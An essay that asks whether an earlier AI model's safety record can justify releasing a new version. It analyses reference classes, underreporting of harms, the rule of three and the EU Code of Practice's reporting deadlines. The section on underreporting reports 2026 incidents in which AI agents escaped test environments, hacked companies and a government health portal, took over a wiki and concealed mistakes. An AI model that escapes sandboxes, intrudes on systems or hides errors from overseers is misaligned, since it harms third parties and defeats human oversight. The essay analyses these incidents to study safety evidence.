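# Can a general-purpose AI model's past safety record justify releasing the next version?

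## The argument from a safety record and its five premises

To argue from a safety record is to judge whether a developer may deploy one AI model by what happened while people used another. Developers make this argument when they present a new model as an update of one that many people already use without trouble. Regulators encounter it when they decide whether the update needs a fresh assessment. The difficulty is that the two models are rarely identical.

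A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas a narrow model does a single job, such as ranking search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. People use systems, so a model's apparent safety record (what is known about harm, near misses and amount of use) is nearly always the record of the model together with whatever its developer had built around it at the time.

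A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model responds to an input. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, in which the model processes vast quantities of text, images or audio for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also fine-tune models after release to keep them up to date without another pre-training run, so one run can lead to many models. A version is one set of weights, and any further training, however slight, makes a new version. A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a pre-training run or a line of development.

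Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. Safeguards are measures that limit harm. Some, like a trained habit of refusing certain requests, are in the weights. Others, such as output filters, usage monitoring and restricted access, are outside the weights, so a developer can change them overnight without making a new version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that fine-tuning, scaffolding and the setting in which a system is used can each shift its risks. They add that a company building on someone else's model may find that the model has changed without notice.

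Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and stress that it comes in many types and degrees. For example, a developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and let customers send requests through a controlled interface. A deployment decision therefore has to settle whether this version, with these tools and safeguards, is safe enough for these users, not just whether its weights are safe. A developer may set out its answer in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that can include past use.

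Past use is appealing as evidence partly because it shows how a model behaves in real deployment, while testing before release has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

### Three kinds of record

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model. Version A is a chat model without tools. In one year it served a billion conversations, with no known serious harm. Version B comes from the same pre-training run, but the developer has trained it further and given it tools to browse the web, run code and act in a user's accounts. The developer wants to offer version B to everyone who now uses version A, and cites version A's safety record from that year as justification.

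A predecessor's safety record comes from an earlier version, usually in the same family, and both the model and its use may have changed between versions.

A model's own record comes from an earlier deployment of the same weights. If the developer had first offered version B to a few hundred business customers and now wanted to open it to the public, it could cite those customers' experience without having to argue that two sets of weights are alike. But the public might use version B differently, and the filters and monitoring might not be the same.

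The market record covers other developers' models. If ten rival models with tools have been on sale for a year without a disaster, the developer of version B may argue that an eleventh adds little risk. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The claim can be true even if the ten rivals are dangerous, so it cannot by itself establish that version B is safe. The market record also offers the least information of the three, because a developer can read its own usage logs but not its rivals'.

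People easily confuse these records with one another. The statement "This kind of model has been out for a year and nothing has happened" could refer to any of them.

### The five premises

Laid out in full, the argument from an old model's record to a new model's release has five premises:

1. If the old model had caused serious harm, someone would have noticed and traced the harm to the model.
2. The old model had enough exposure to put a useful upper limit on the risk at issue.
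3. The new model resembles the old one in whatever drives that risk.
4. People will use the new model in conditions similar to those in which they used the old one.
5. The risk that the old model ran was acceptable.

The conclusion is that the new model's risk is acceptable too. Premises 1 and 2 use the absence of reported problems to estimate how risky the old model was. Premises 3 and 4 extend that estimate to the new model, and premise 5 makes it a reason to release.

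The argument needs premise 1 because "no known serious harm" covers only the harms people know about. A user who was harmed by following version A's advice may never have told anyone where the advice came from, and a fraudster who drafted letters with it has good reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. So version A could be harmful even if its developer knows of no serious harm.

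Exposure, in premise 2, means the amount of relevant use in which the harm could have occurred. It must be counted separately for each risk, because the same record may contain ample exposure to one risk and none to another. Version A's year of a billion conversations provides a great deal of exposure for some harms. But if one conversation in a million touches on growing a dangerous pathogen, the year contains about a thousand occasions on which that harm could have occurred. For harms that require the model to act in a user's accounts, it contains none, because version A had no tools.

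Premise 3 requires the two versions to be similar in whatever causes the risk. Shared pre-training is a good reason to expect version B to contain much of the same information as version A. That similarity matters if the concern is dangerous information, but it matters less if the concern is whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because developers train refusals during post-training, where the two versions differ. An overall similarity score would be of little use because the features that cause one risk may not cause another.

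Engineers call the conditions in premise 4 the operational profile, meaning the mix of tasks, users, tools and circumstances in which a system runs, and the share of each. Version B's tools fall mainly under this premise, although they can also bring out abilities that the weights already had. The two premises about likeness are hard to separate in practice. When a model becomes more capable, people give it harder jobs and watch it less closely, so changing the model also changes how it is used.

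Premise 5 is easy to overlook because a model already on the market looks approved. Even a perfect match between the two versions would show only that B is about as risky as A. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI systems with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified, and infer that a system is safe if it is no worse than that baseline. Risk can also build up over a series of such comparisons. If each version is 10 percent riskier than the one before, close enough to pass as similar, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

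A developer can fairly reply that the record is offered as one piece of evidence alongside test results and safeguards, not as proof. Each premise then needs less support, but the argument still depends on all five. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only 59 percent sure of all five, though this figure is rough because the premises are not really independent. A false premise would not show that version B is dangerous, but it would mean that version A's year-long record has little bearing on whether version B is safe, so the case for release would have to rest on other evidence.

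### One model, many reference classes

Premises 3 and 4 both depend on a choice of comparison that philosophers of probability have worried about since the nineteenth century. Estimating the risk of a new case from past ones requires assigning it to a set of past cases, called its reference class, and calculating how often the event occurred in that set. Every case belongs to many reference classes, which give different rates.

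The English logician John Venn described this problem in 1866 using the example of an insurer assessing a man named John Smith. Smith is an animal, a man, an Englishman, a resident of some district and a member of some trade, and each of these classes has its own death rate. The wide classes supply plenty of data, but their members are not much like him, while the narrow classes that resemble him closely contain too few people for a stable rate. Venn advised dropping one attribute after another to widen the class, until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in likeness. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem. His rule, as Thorn recounts in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, is to use the most specific class for which one has a warranted and reasonably precise rate.

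The rule is hard to apply to version B. The most specific class contains only version B, which has no record, so a wider class is needed. It could include earlier versions from the same family or other models with tools. Suppose the family has 25 earlier versions, none with tools, and one of them was involved in a serious incident in its first year. The class "all versions of this family" then gives a rate of 4 percent. Suppose also that ten models from other developers have tools, and three of them had a serious incident in their first year. The class "all models with tool access" then gives a rate of 30 percent. Version B belongs to both classes, and neither contains the other, so Reichenbach's preference for the more specific class does not determine which rate to use.

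Venn had also seen this harder form. In his example, nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it, and John Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Both statistics can be true, yet one suggests that Madeira would harm him and the other that it would help him. Thorn notes that the rate for people in both groups can't be calculated from the two separate rates, because they place no constraint on it unless one of them is exactly zero or one. Version B's real risk could therefore lie below 4 percent or above 30.

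Reichenbach's advice for such cases was to collect data on the overlap. Here the overlap is versions of this family with tools, and version B is the first of them. The advice is sound, but following it means running version B, in tests or with a small group of users. The developer would then be relying on version B's own record, and version A's billion conversations would no longer be part of the argument.

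Thorn thinks one can often draw a reasonable conclusion without more data. He pairs each member of one class with each member of the other, keeps only the pairs in which both members have the property in question or both lack it, and calculates the share of those pairs that have it. If the property's rates in the two classes are *r* and *s*, the answer is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)). His example is a tenant in a building where 60 percent of the people in south-facing flats own a car and 40 percent of those on the third floor do. For a tenant in both groups, the formula gives 50 percent, which seems fair. For version B, with rates of 4 and 30 percent, it gives about 1.8 percent, lower than either class. This is because the formula treats 50 percent as neutral, so two rates below that count as separate reasons to think an incident unlikely, and they reinforce each other. A regulator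 is unlikely to accept that learning of version B's tools, with their 30 percent rate, should make it look safer than its family. Thorn also restricts the method to cases where one has no informative rate for any narrower class, so even a modest set of trials on version B could replace the formula's answer.

Adopting a different theory of probability does not easily solve the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem, often seen as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, also arises in some form for rival views, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency. The exceptions are views so permissive that they give no guidance. He proposed treating probability as always relative to a condition. Version B would then have no unconditional risk of harm. It would have one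 risk given that it belongs to the family and another given that it has tools. Hájek grants that this leaves open which condition a person should act on, which the developer needs to know.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone predicting many individual cases at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. These tools could therefore help a developer predict which of a million conversations will go wrong, but they would not solve the problem for the release of version B, which is a single case.

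Venn supposed that anyone forced to decide about John Smith would go by his consumption, because the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. He acknowledged that this judgment came from outside the statistics. Premise 3 requires the same kind of knowledge. Someone has to know whether shared pre-training matters a lot to the risk at issue, as lungs do to health, or only a little, as birthplace does, and they can't learn that from a count of past incidents.

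Venn also held that a rate taken from a mixed group applies only while the mix stays the same. If nine in ten of the English travellers die, and the travellers include both the robust and the sick, the figure holds only while the two kinds travel in the same proportions. Version A's billion conversations are a mixed group that includes homework, recipes and code. A rate drawn from them can fail for version B if the mix changes, even if no single kind of conversation has become riskier.

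Once consumptive Englishmen learn that his insurer charges consumptives less, they will all apply as consumptives, and both sets of tables will become inaccurate. A developer has a similar incentive to choose a favorable reference class for its own model. It will call version B the next member of a well-behaved family, while a critic will call it one more model with tools, and both descriptions are accurate. To limit the developer's freedom to choose, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets conditions that a model must meet before a developer may use it as a "safe reference model" for another.

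## Whether past harm would show in the record

Whichever reference class a developer chooses, the harm rate is the number of recorded harmful cases divided by the number of uses. That rate is too low if people missed some harmful cases. Premise 1 is that they did not miss the serious ones.

For a harm to enter a safety record, someone has to notice it, trace it to a particular version of a model, and report it to the developer, a regulator or the public. The record also has to include how much the model was used, because ten frauds in a thousand conversations is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. Some harms go unnoticed, untraced or unreported, and these losses multiply. Suppose version A, the chat model with a year of use, helped with 1,000 frauds. The victims notice half of them. Investigators connect a fifth of those 500 with an AI model, and half of the resulting 100 with version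 A. Somebody reports a fifth of the remaining 50, so the record contains ten of the 1,000 frauds. These shares are invented, but none is extreme. If each harm has a 1 percent chance of reaching the record, the record would still be empty more than a third of the time after a hundred harms.

### From the harm to the report

Many people whom a model harms never learn that anything went wrong. A patient who follows a wrong answer about a drug may blame the illness. Models also sometimes hide their mistakes from users. Six reports of misbehaviour by its models that OpenAI published in September 2026 included such cases, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. If a model behaves differently when someone is observing it, its record is not a fair sample of its behaviour.

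Noticing a harm can be much easier than tracing it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, disclosed that someone using powerful autonomous AI had broken into its systems, but it did not name a culprit. Nearly a week later, MyJoyOnline reports, OpenAI said that its own models had escaped from a closed test environment and carried out the attack. It later added that they had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the attack was under control and the FBI knew about it. If they are right, Hugging Face had evidence of the harm for some days before anyone connected it to OpenAI's evidence of which models were responsible.

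A fraud victim is less able than Hugging Face to trace the harm to a particular model. The victim has a letter that any of a dozen models or a person could have written. Even someone who knows which product generated it may not know which version was running that day.

Someone who knows about an incident may still not report it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there by rebuilding deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of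 its lawyers had pressured the employees.

OpenAI's explanation was that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may well be sincere, but a developer that doesn't report repeats of known behaviour omits the data needed to calculate how often the behaviour happens.

### The delays of 2026

The best-documented delay concerns the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of the site. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, that OpenAI did not intend to release it, and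 that it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare intrusion when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went back through what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the email a day and a half later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government announced the breach on 24 September, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators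 would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

The description of the incident also changed. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, in the statement IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but maintained that the model had not accessed individual patient records. So the record can include an incident but misstate its severity.

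Suppose that during these months OpenAI had argued for releasing a new browsing agent on the grounds that its earlier agents had stayed within their permissions. For the first 54 days it would have counted the June run as clean, because nobody at the company knew otherwise. For the next 29 days it could have corrected its count, but a regulator or customer checking the claim could not have found the error. The agency then learned what had happened two weeks before the public did.

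Other developers had similar gaps between incident and disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed breaches in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Google confirmed in September that a test in May had led to breaches. Its Gemini model had hacked several systems by guessing login credentials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The longest of these gaps involved a less serious incident. In October 2025, an OpenAI model that could not find a source during a test uploaded a file to the internet to cite it. OpenAI disclosed this eleven months later, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

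| Incident | Happened | Disclosed | What a release decision in between would have wrongly counted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | September 2026 | A test of whether the model cites real sources |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | July 2026 | Cyber evaluations from April onwards |
| Google's Gemini breaches several systems | May 2026 | September 2026 | The May test |
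| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | Training and evaluation runs in June |

At least one company released a model during such a gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. It disclosed its breaches at least a month later, so anyone who judged the release by the public record would have counted the April evaluations as clean. If Anthropic did not yet know about the breaches, its own count was wrong too.

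All the incidents in the table happened in tests or training, so they should not be counted as harms from customer use. An experimental model without its usual safeguards is also a poor guide to a public product, but the incidents do provide evidence about how well a developer detects harm. In a test, the developer sets the task, runs the software and can keep a complete log without having to protect customers' privacy. Even so, OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare intrusion, and found it only after the shock of a different incident. OpenAI may watch its public products more closely than it watched those runs, but it has less access to what its customers do.

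Harms from customer use tend to surface in other ways, such as lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Courts may reject some of these allegations. A suit also depends on a family finding the conversations, connecting them with the death and being willing to sue, so a death won't appear in any count if nobody opens the chat history.

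### Logs, downloads and databases

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search the conversations for signs of problems. OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes one method, in which other models, called AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. OpenAI then groups the suspicious cases by theme. This can reveal problems that no user reported, but it covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also works best when the person harmed is the one typing and is unhappy about it. A fraudster who gets a convincing letter has no reason to sound upset, nor does someone who has just received confident but dangerous advice.

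Conversation logs also don't record what users do after the conversation. If version A explains how to do a laboratory procedure, the developer can see the explanation but not whether anyone followed it. If a customer has built the model into its own product, the developer may see the requests that product sends without knowing who made them or what happens to the answers.

When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer has no logs of use on other people's computers, because the software sends nothing back. The developer can count downloads, but they are a poor measure of exposure because one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people. Users can also fine-tune their copies, so a harm traced to such a model may have come from a version the original developer never made or tested. If the developer also offers the model through its own service, it has logs only for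 that use, and people who want to avoid monitoring have good reason to download the model instead. Open weights do help with tracing in one way, because anyone who kept a copy can rerun the exact version years later to see whether it could have produced a suspect output.

Public incident databases fill some of these gaps. They gather reports of AI-related harm from news stories, court cases, researchers and members of the public. One well-documented entry is enough to refute the claim that a kind of harm has never happened, and a detailed entry can show a developer what to test for. But a database can't show how often harm occurs, because it includes only the cases that somebody noticed, traced to a model and thought worth reporting, and it doesn't record how much people used the model. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents for version A and three for a rival, but people used version A a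 hundred times as much. Version A then has a tenth of the rival's rate of reported incidents per use. Even that comparison fails if journalists write more about the better-known product. Mistakes can also inflate the count, as when two outlets describe one event so differently that it becomes two entries, or when someone blames a model for a harm it had no part in.

A developer's own published reports have the same limits. OpenAI warned that its six reports of September 2026 were neither a complete account nor evidence of how often such behaviour happens, according to NDTV. The reports left out the Medicare intrusion, which the company had documented five weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* puts cases that affect outsiders on a slow track. The company aims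 to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but the slow track has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Waiting can be reasonable, since the affected party may need time to close a security hole. But the incidents that matter most to a release decision, those with a victim outside the company, can therefore take longest to become public.

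### Monitoring and deadlines in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice adds more to the safety record than any developer's voluntary scheme described here. Its rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code is also voluntary, as one way of complying with the AI Act, and its drafters assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

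Companies that sign the Code must carry out "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. It also suggests watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, which is about the best a developer can do for a model that people run on their own machines. Signatories should also check police reports, news stories and incident databases for serious incidents, and tell users and companies that modify their models how to report them.

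When a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, whether directly or indirectly, it must send a first report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time allowed depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model's weights leave the developer's control;
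- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The same deadlines apply if the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. It must update the authorities at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The later reports add a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

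All four deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. If the Medicare intrusion had hit an agency in the EU and counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had five days to make its first report. It knew by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 17 August. That is more than three weeks before it actually wrote to Services Australia, but still 59 days after the intrusion, because the deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the intrusion any sooner.

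A deadline that starts with awareness can also reward a company for not looking, since a developer that never reviews its old runs never triggers the deadline for any incidents in them. The Code addresses this with a duty to monitor. It also warns that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone learns of an incident, so signatories have to keep track of it beforehand. But the word "appropriate" leaves companies considerable choice over how hard to look.

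Some incidents may also fall outside the categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, although a near miss involving the model or a similar one can require a company to revise its risk assessment.

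The Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply to a risk if the company has shown that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The exemption saves effort where the risk seems low, but when a company has used one model's record to clear another, fewer outsiders will be examining the second model for signs that the company was wrong.

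### Which harms are hard to miss

A developer can reply that a release decision mainly concerns catastrophes, which nobody overlooks. If version A had shut down a city's power grid, the city would have noticed. This reply is good for harms that are sudden, physical and concentrated in one place, especially when the model acts directly and leaves evidence of its involvement. Even a patchy reporting system would probably catch such harms, so a year without reports of any is real evidence that none occurred.

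A safety record is weaker evidence when the harm is obvious but the model's part in it isn't. The Future of Life Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced questions about his company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, and maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

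The reply also fails when harm is delayed. Someone might use version A this year to get past an obstacle in growing a pathogen, then release the pathogen three years later. The attack would be impossible to overlook, but version A's record would stay clean until then, and the developer might already have relied on that record to release several successors. Harms spread thinly over many people can go unnoticed permanently. If version A raised everyone's losses from fraud by 2 percent, the total could be enormous without any single case looking unusual. Intrusions that break nothing are also easy to miss, as the Medicare portal case showed.

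For harms of these kinds, a developer who relies on premise 1 needs some evidence of how well it detects them. It could plant known examples in its logs and count how many its reviewers find. If they find 60 out of 200, they catch about 30 percent, so finding ten real cases would suggest that about 33 occurred. The estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the method can't estimate harms that leave no trace in the logs.

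## How much a record without accidents can prove

Suppose people did notice, trace and report every serious harm, so version A's billion conversations really caused none. Premise 2 is that a clean record of this size puts a useful upper limit on the risk. Statisticians estimate that limit with a shortcut called the rule of three.

Let *p* be the chance that any one conversation causes a serious harm. Assume that this chance is the same in every conversation and that the conversations are independent, so a harm in one makes a harm in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that *n* conversations are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

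(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one harm would have exceeded 95 percent.

Version A's billion clean conversations therefore put an upper limit of about 3 in a billion on its rate of harm. The record is strong evidence against much higher rates, since a rate of one in a million would have produced about a thousand harms. But if version B is just as safe and has five billion conversations, version A's record can't rule out a rate that would mean 15 serious harms.

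The bound is also sensitive to single harms and to underreporting. One harm in the billion conversations would raise it to about 4.7 in a billion, and the developer would need nearly 60 percent more conversations without another harm to bring it back down to 3. If only 1 percent of harms are recorded, the bound from an empty record is 300 in a billion.

### Choosing what to count

The figure of 3 in a billion applies only to harms that any conversation could cause. Suppose 2,000 of version A's users each tried once to get its help with a serious cyberattack, and none succeeded. Then *n* is 2,000, and the upper bound on the success rate is 0.15 percent per attempt. If 100,000 people make the same attempt with version B, a success rate at that bound would mean 150 successes.

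Some catastrophes depend less on the number of conversations than on how long a model has been available, for instance because someone needs time to discover what it can do. For these, the natural unit is time. Version A's clean year limits the rate only to three catastrophes a year, which is useless as an assurance, and six clean months would limit it only to six a year. Limiting the rate to one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

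A developer deciding whether to release version B also needs to know how often its new versions turn out to be dangerous. All of version A's conversations came from the same weights, so they count as one case for this purpose. Suppose the developer has released 20 versions and none caused a serious harm. With so few cases, the exact formula is better than the shortcut, and it puts the upper bound on the rate of dangerous versions at 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 versions with no serious harm.

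| What the developer counts | Clean record | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 in a billion per conversation |
| Attempts to cause the harm | 2,000 | 0.15 percent per attempt |
| Time | 1 year | 3 a year |
| Versions | 20 | 14 percent per version |

An upper bound is pessimistic, so a developer might prefer a best estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one for a company whose previous *n* products all met their reliability targets. If the products are independent trials with the same unknown chance of success, and nobody has any earlier opinion about that chance, the next one will succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 20 clean versions this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5 percent chance that the next version fails.

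Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. They could see obvious similarities, such as the same company, tools and application, but knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software were. A developer could fairly object that its versions aren't random draws, since it knows what it changed and why. But then the case for release would rest mostly on that knowledge, and very little on the number of past versions.

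### How long a clean record takes

Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run without failure for a period *t*₀. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of it running for a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore only one half. For version A, that period is a billion conversations, and the chance of five billion more without failure is one in six.

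This result is pessimistic because it ignores everything else people know about the system. Prior knowledge can improve the odds, but for very safe systems nearly all the confidence has to come from it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in that even chance before the test begins.

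Aviation shows how large the gap can be. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not extravagant, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure in any one system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one.

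Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies on test, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can run a great many copies at the same time. If version A's conversations lasted six minutes each, its one year of service amounted to 100 million hours. That is enormous by test-bench standards, but it shows only that the rate of harm is at most 3 per 100 million hours, 30 times the aviation figure. Version A would need 30 years at the same level of use to show that it meets the aviation figure, and the developer wants to replace it after one.

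The same arithmetic applies to cars. In *Driving to safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, a figure quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018). This follows from the rule of three, because 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to travel that far. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even without a death, that distance would show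 only that the death rate was below about 200 times the human rate.

Showing that a new system is *better* than the old one takes even longer, because the evidence has to distinguish two similar accident rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles. It criticises the estimate because the calculation relied on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. A better method could change the number of miles, but no method can get much information from such rare events.

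Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward is unlikely to shorten the wait much, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an experiment in which six rounds of fixing cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

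A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Strictly speaking, use before a fix counts towards the new program's record only as far as people trust the fix.

### The cost of a small doubt

That trust is rarely complete, and a small shortfall can matter more than the whole of the old record. Let *s* be the probability that version B is comparable to version A in whatever drives the risk. Let *p* be version B's rate of harm if the two are comparable, and *q* its rate if they are not. The expected rate is:

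total rate = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

Suppose the developer is 99 percent sure that the versions are comparable. Let *p*, the accident rate if they are comparable, be 3 in a billion, based on version A's record, and let *q*, the rate if they aren't, be 1 in 100,000. The comparable case contributes about 3 in a billion to the expected rate, and the 1 percent chance that they aren't comparable contributes 100 in a billion. The total is about 103 in a billion, or about 34 times the rate that version A's record suggests.

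A longer record for version A would hardly help. Ten billion clean conversations instead of one billion would lower the total by less than 3 percent, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about whether the versions are comparable. To keep the total below twice *p*, the developer would have to be 99.97 percent sure that they are. It's hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence about a retrained model.

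This calculation is weak because *q* is a guess. Littlewood and Strigini suggest, as a cautious minimum, assuming that a system will fail whenever one of the assumptions behind its safety is false. That makes *q* equal to 1 and the total rate 1 percent. Version A's record can't rule out this value for version B. The value seems absurd for a chat model, since a version that harmed someone in every conversation would be withdrawn within a day, but the developer would have to run version B to discover the harm.

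Trials of version B can detect high values of *q* much more reliably than low ones. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, version B would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million conversations without a harm, so a clean trial of that size would almost rule out that rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, version B would complete the same trial without a harm about 90 percent of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence against that rate. After a clean trial, the true rate could still be too low for the trial to expose but higher than the developer would accept.

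### Working from the worst case

Conservative Bayesian inference is a systematic way to handle such leftover doubts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates, and then updates it with evidence. Few assessors can defend a complete prior. They may have good reason to be 90 percent sure that a rate is below some limit, but no reason to divide the other 10 percent in any particular way among the rates above it.

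The conservative method asks for less:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000."
2. The assessor considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs.
3. The assessor updates all of them on the same evidence, such as 1,000 clean runs.
4. The assessor reports the worst result that any of them gives.

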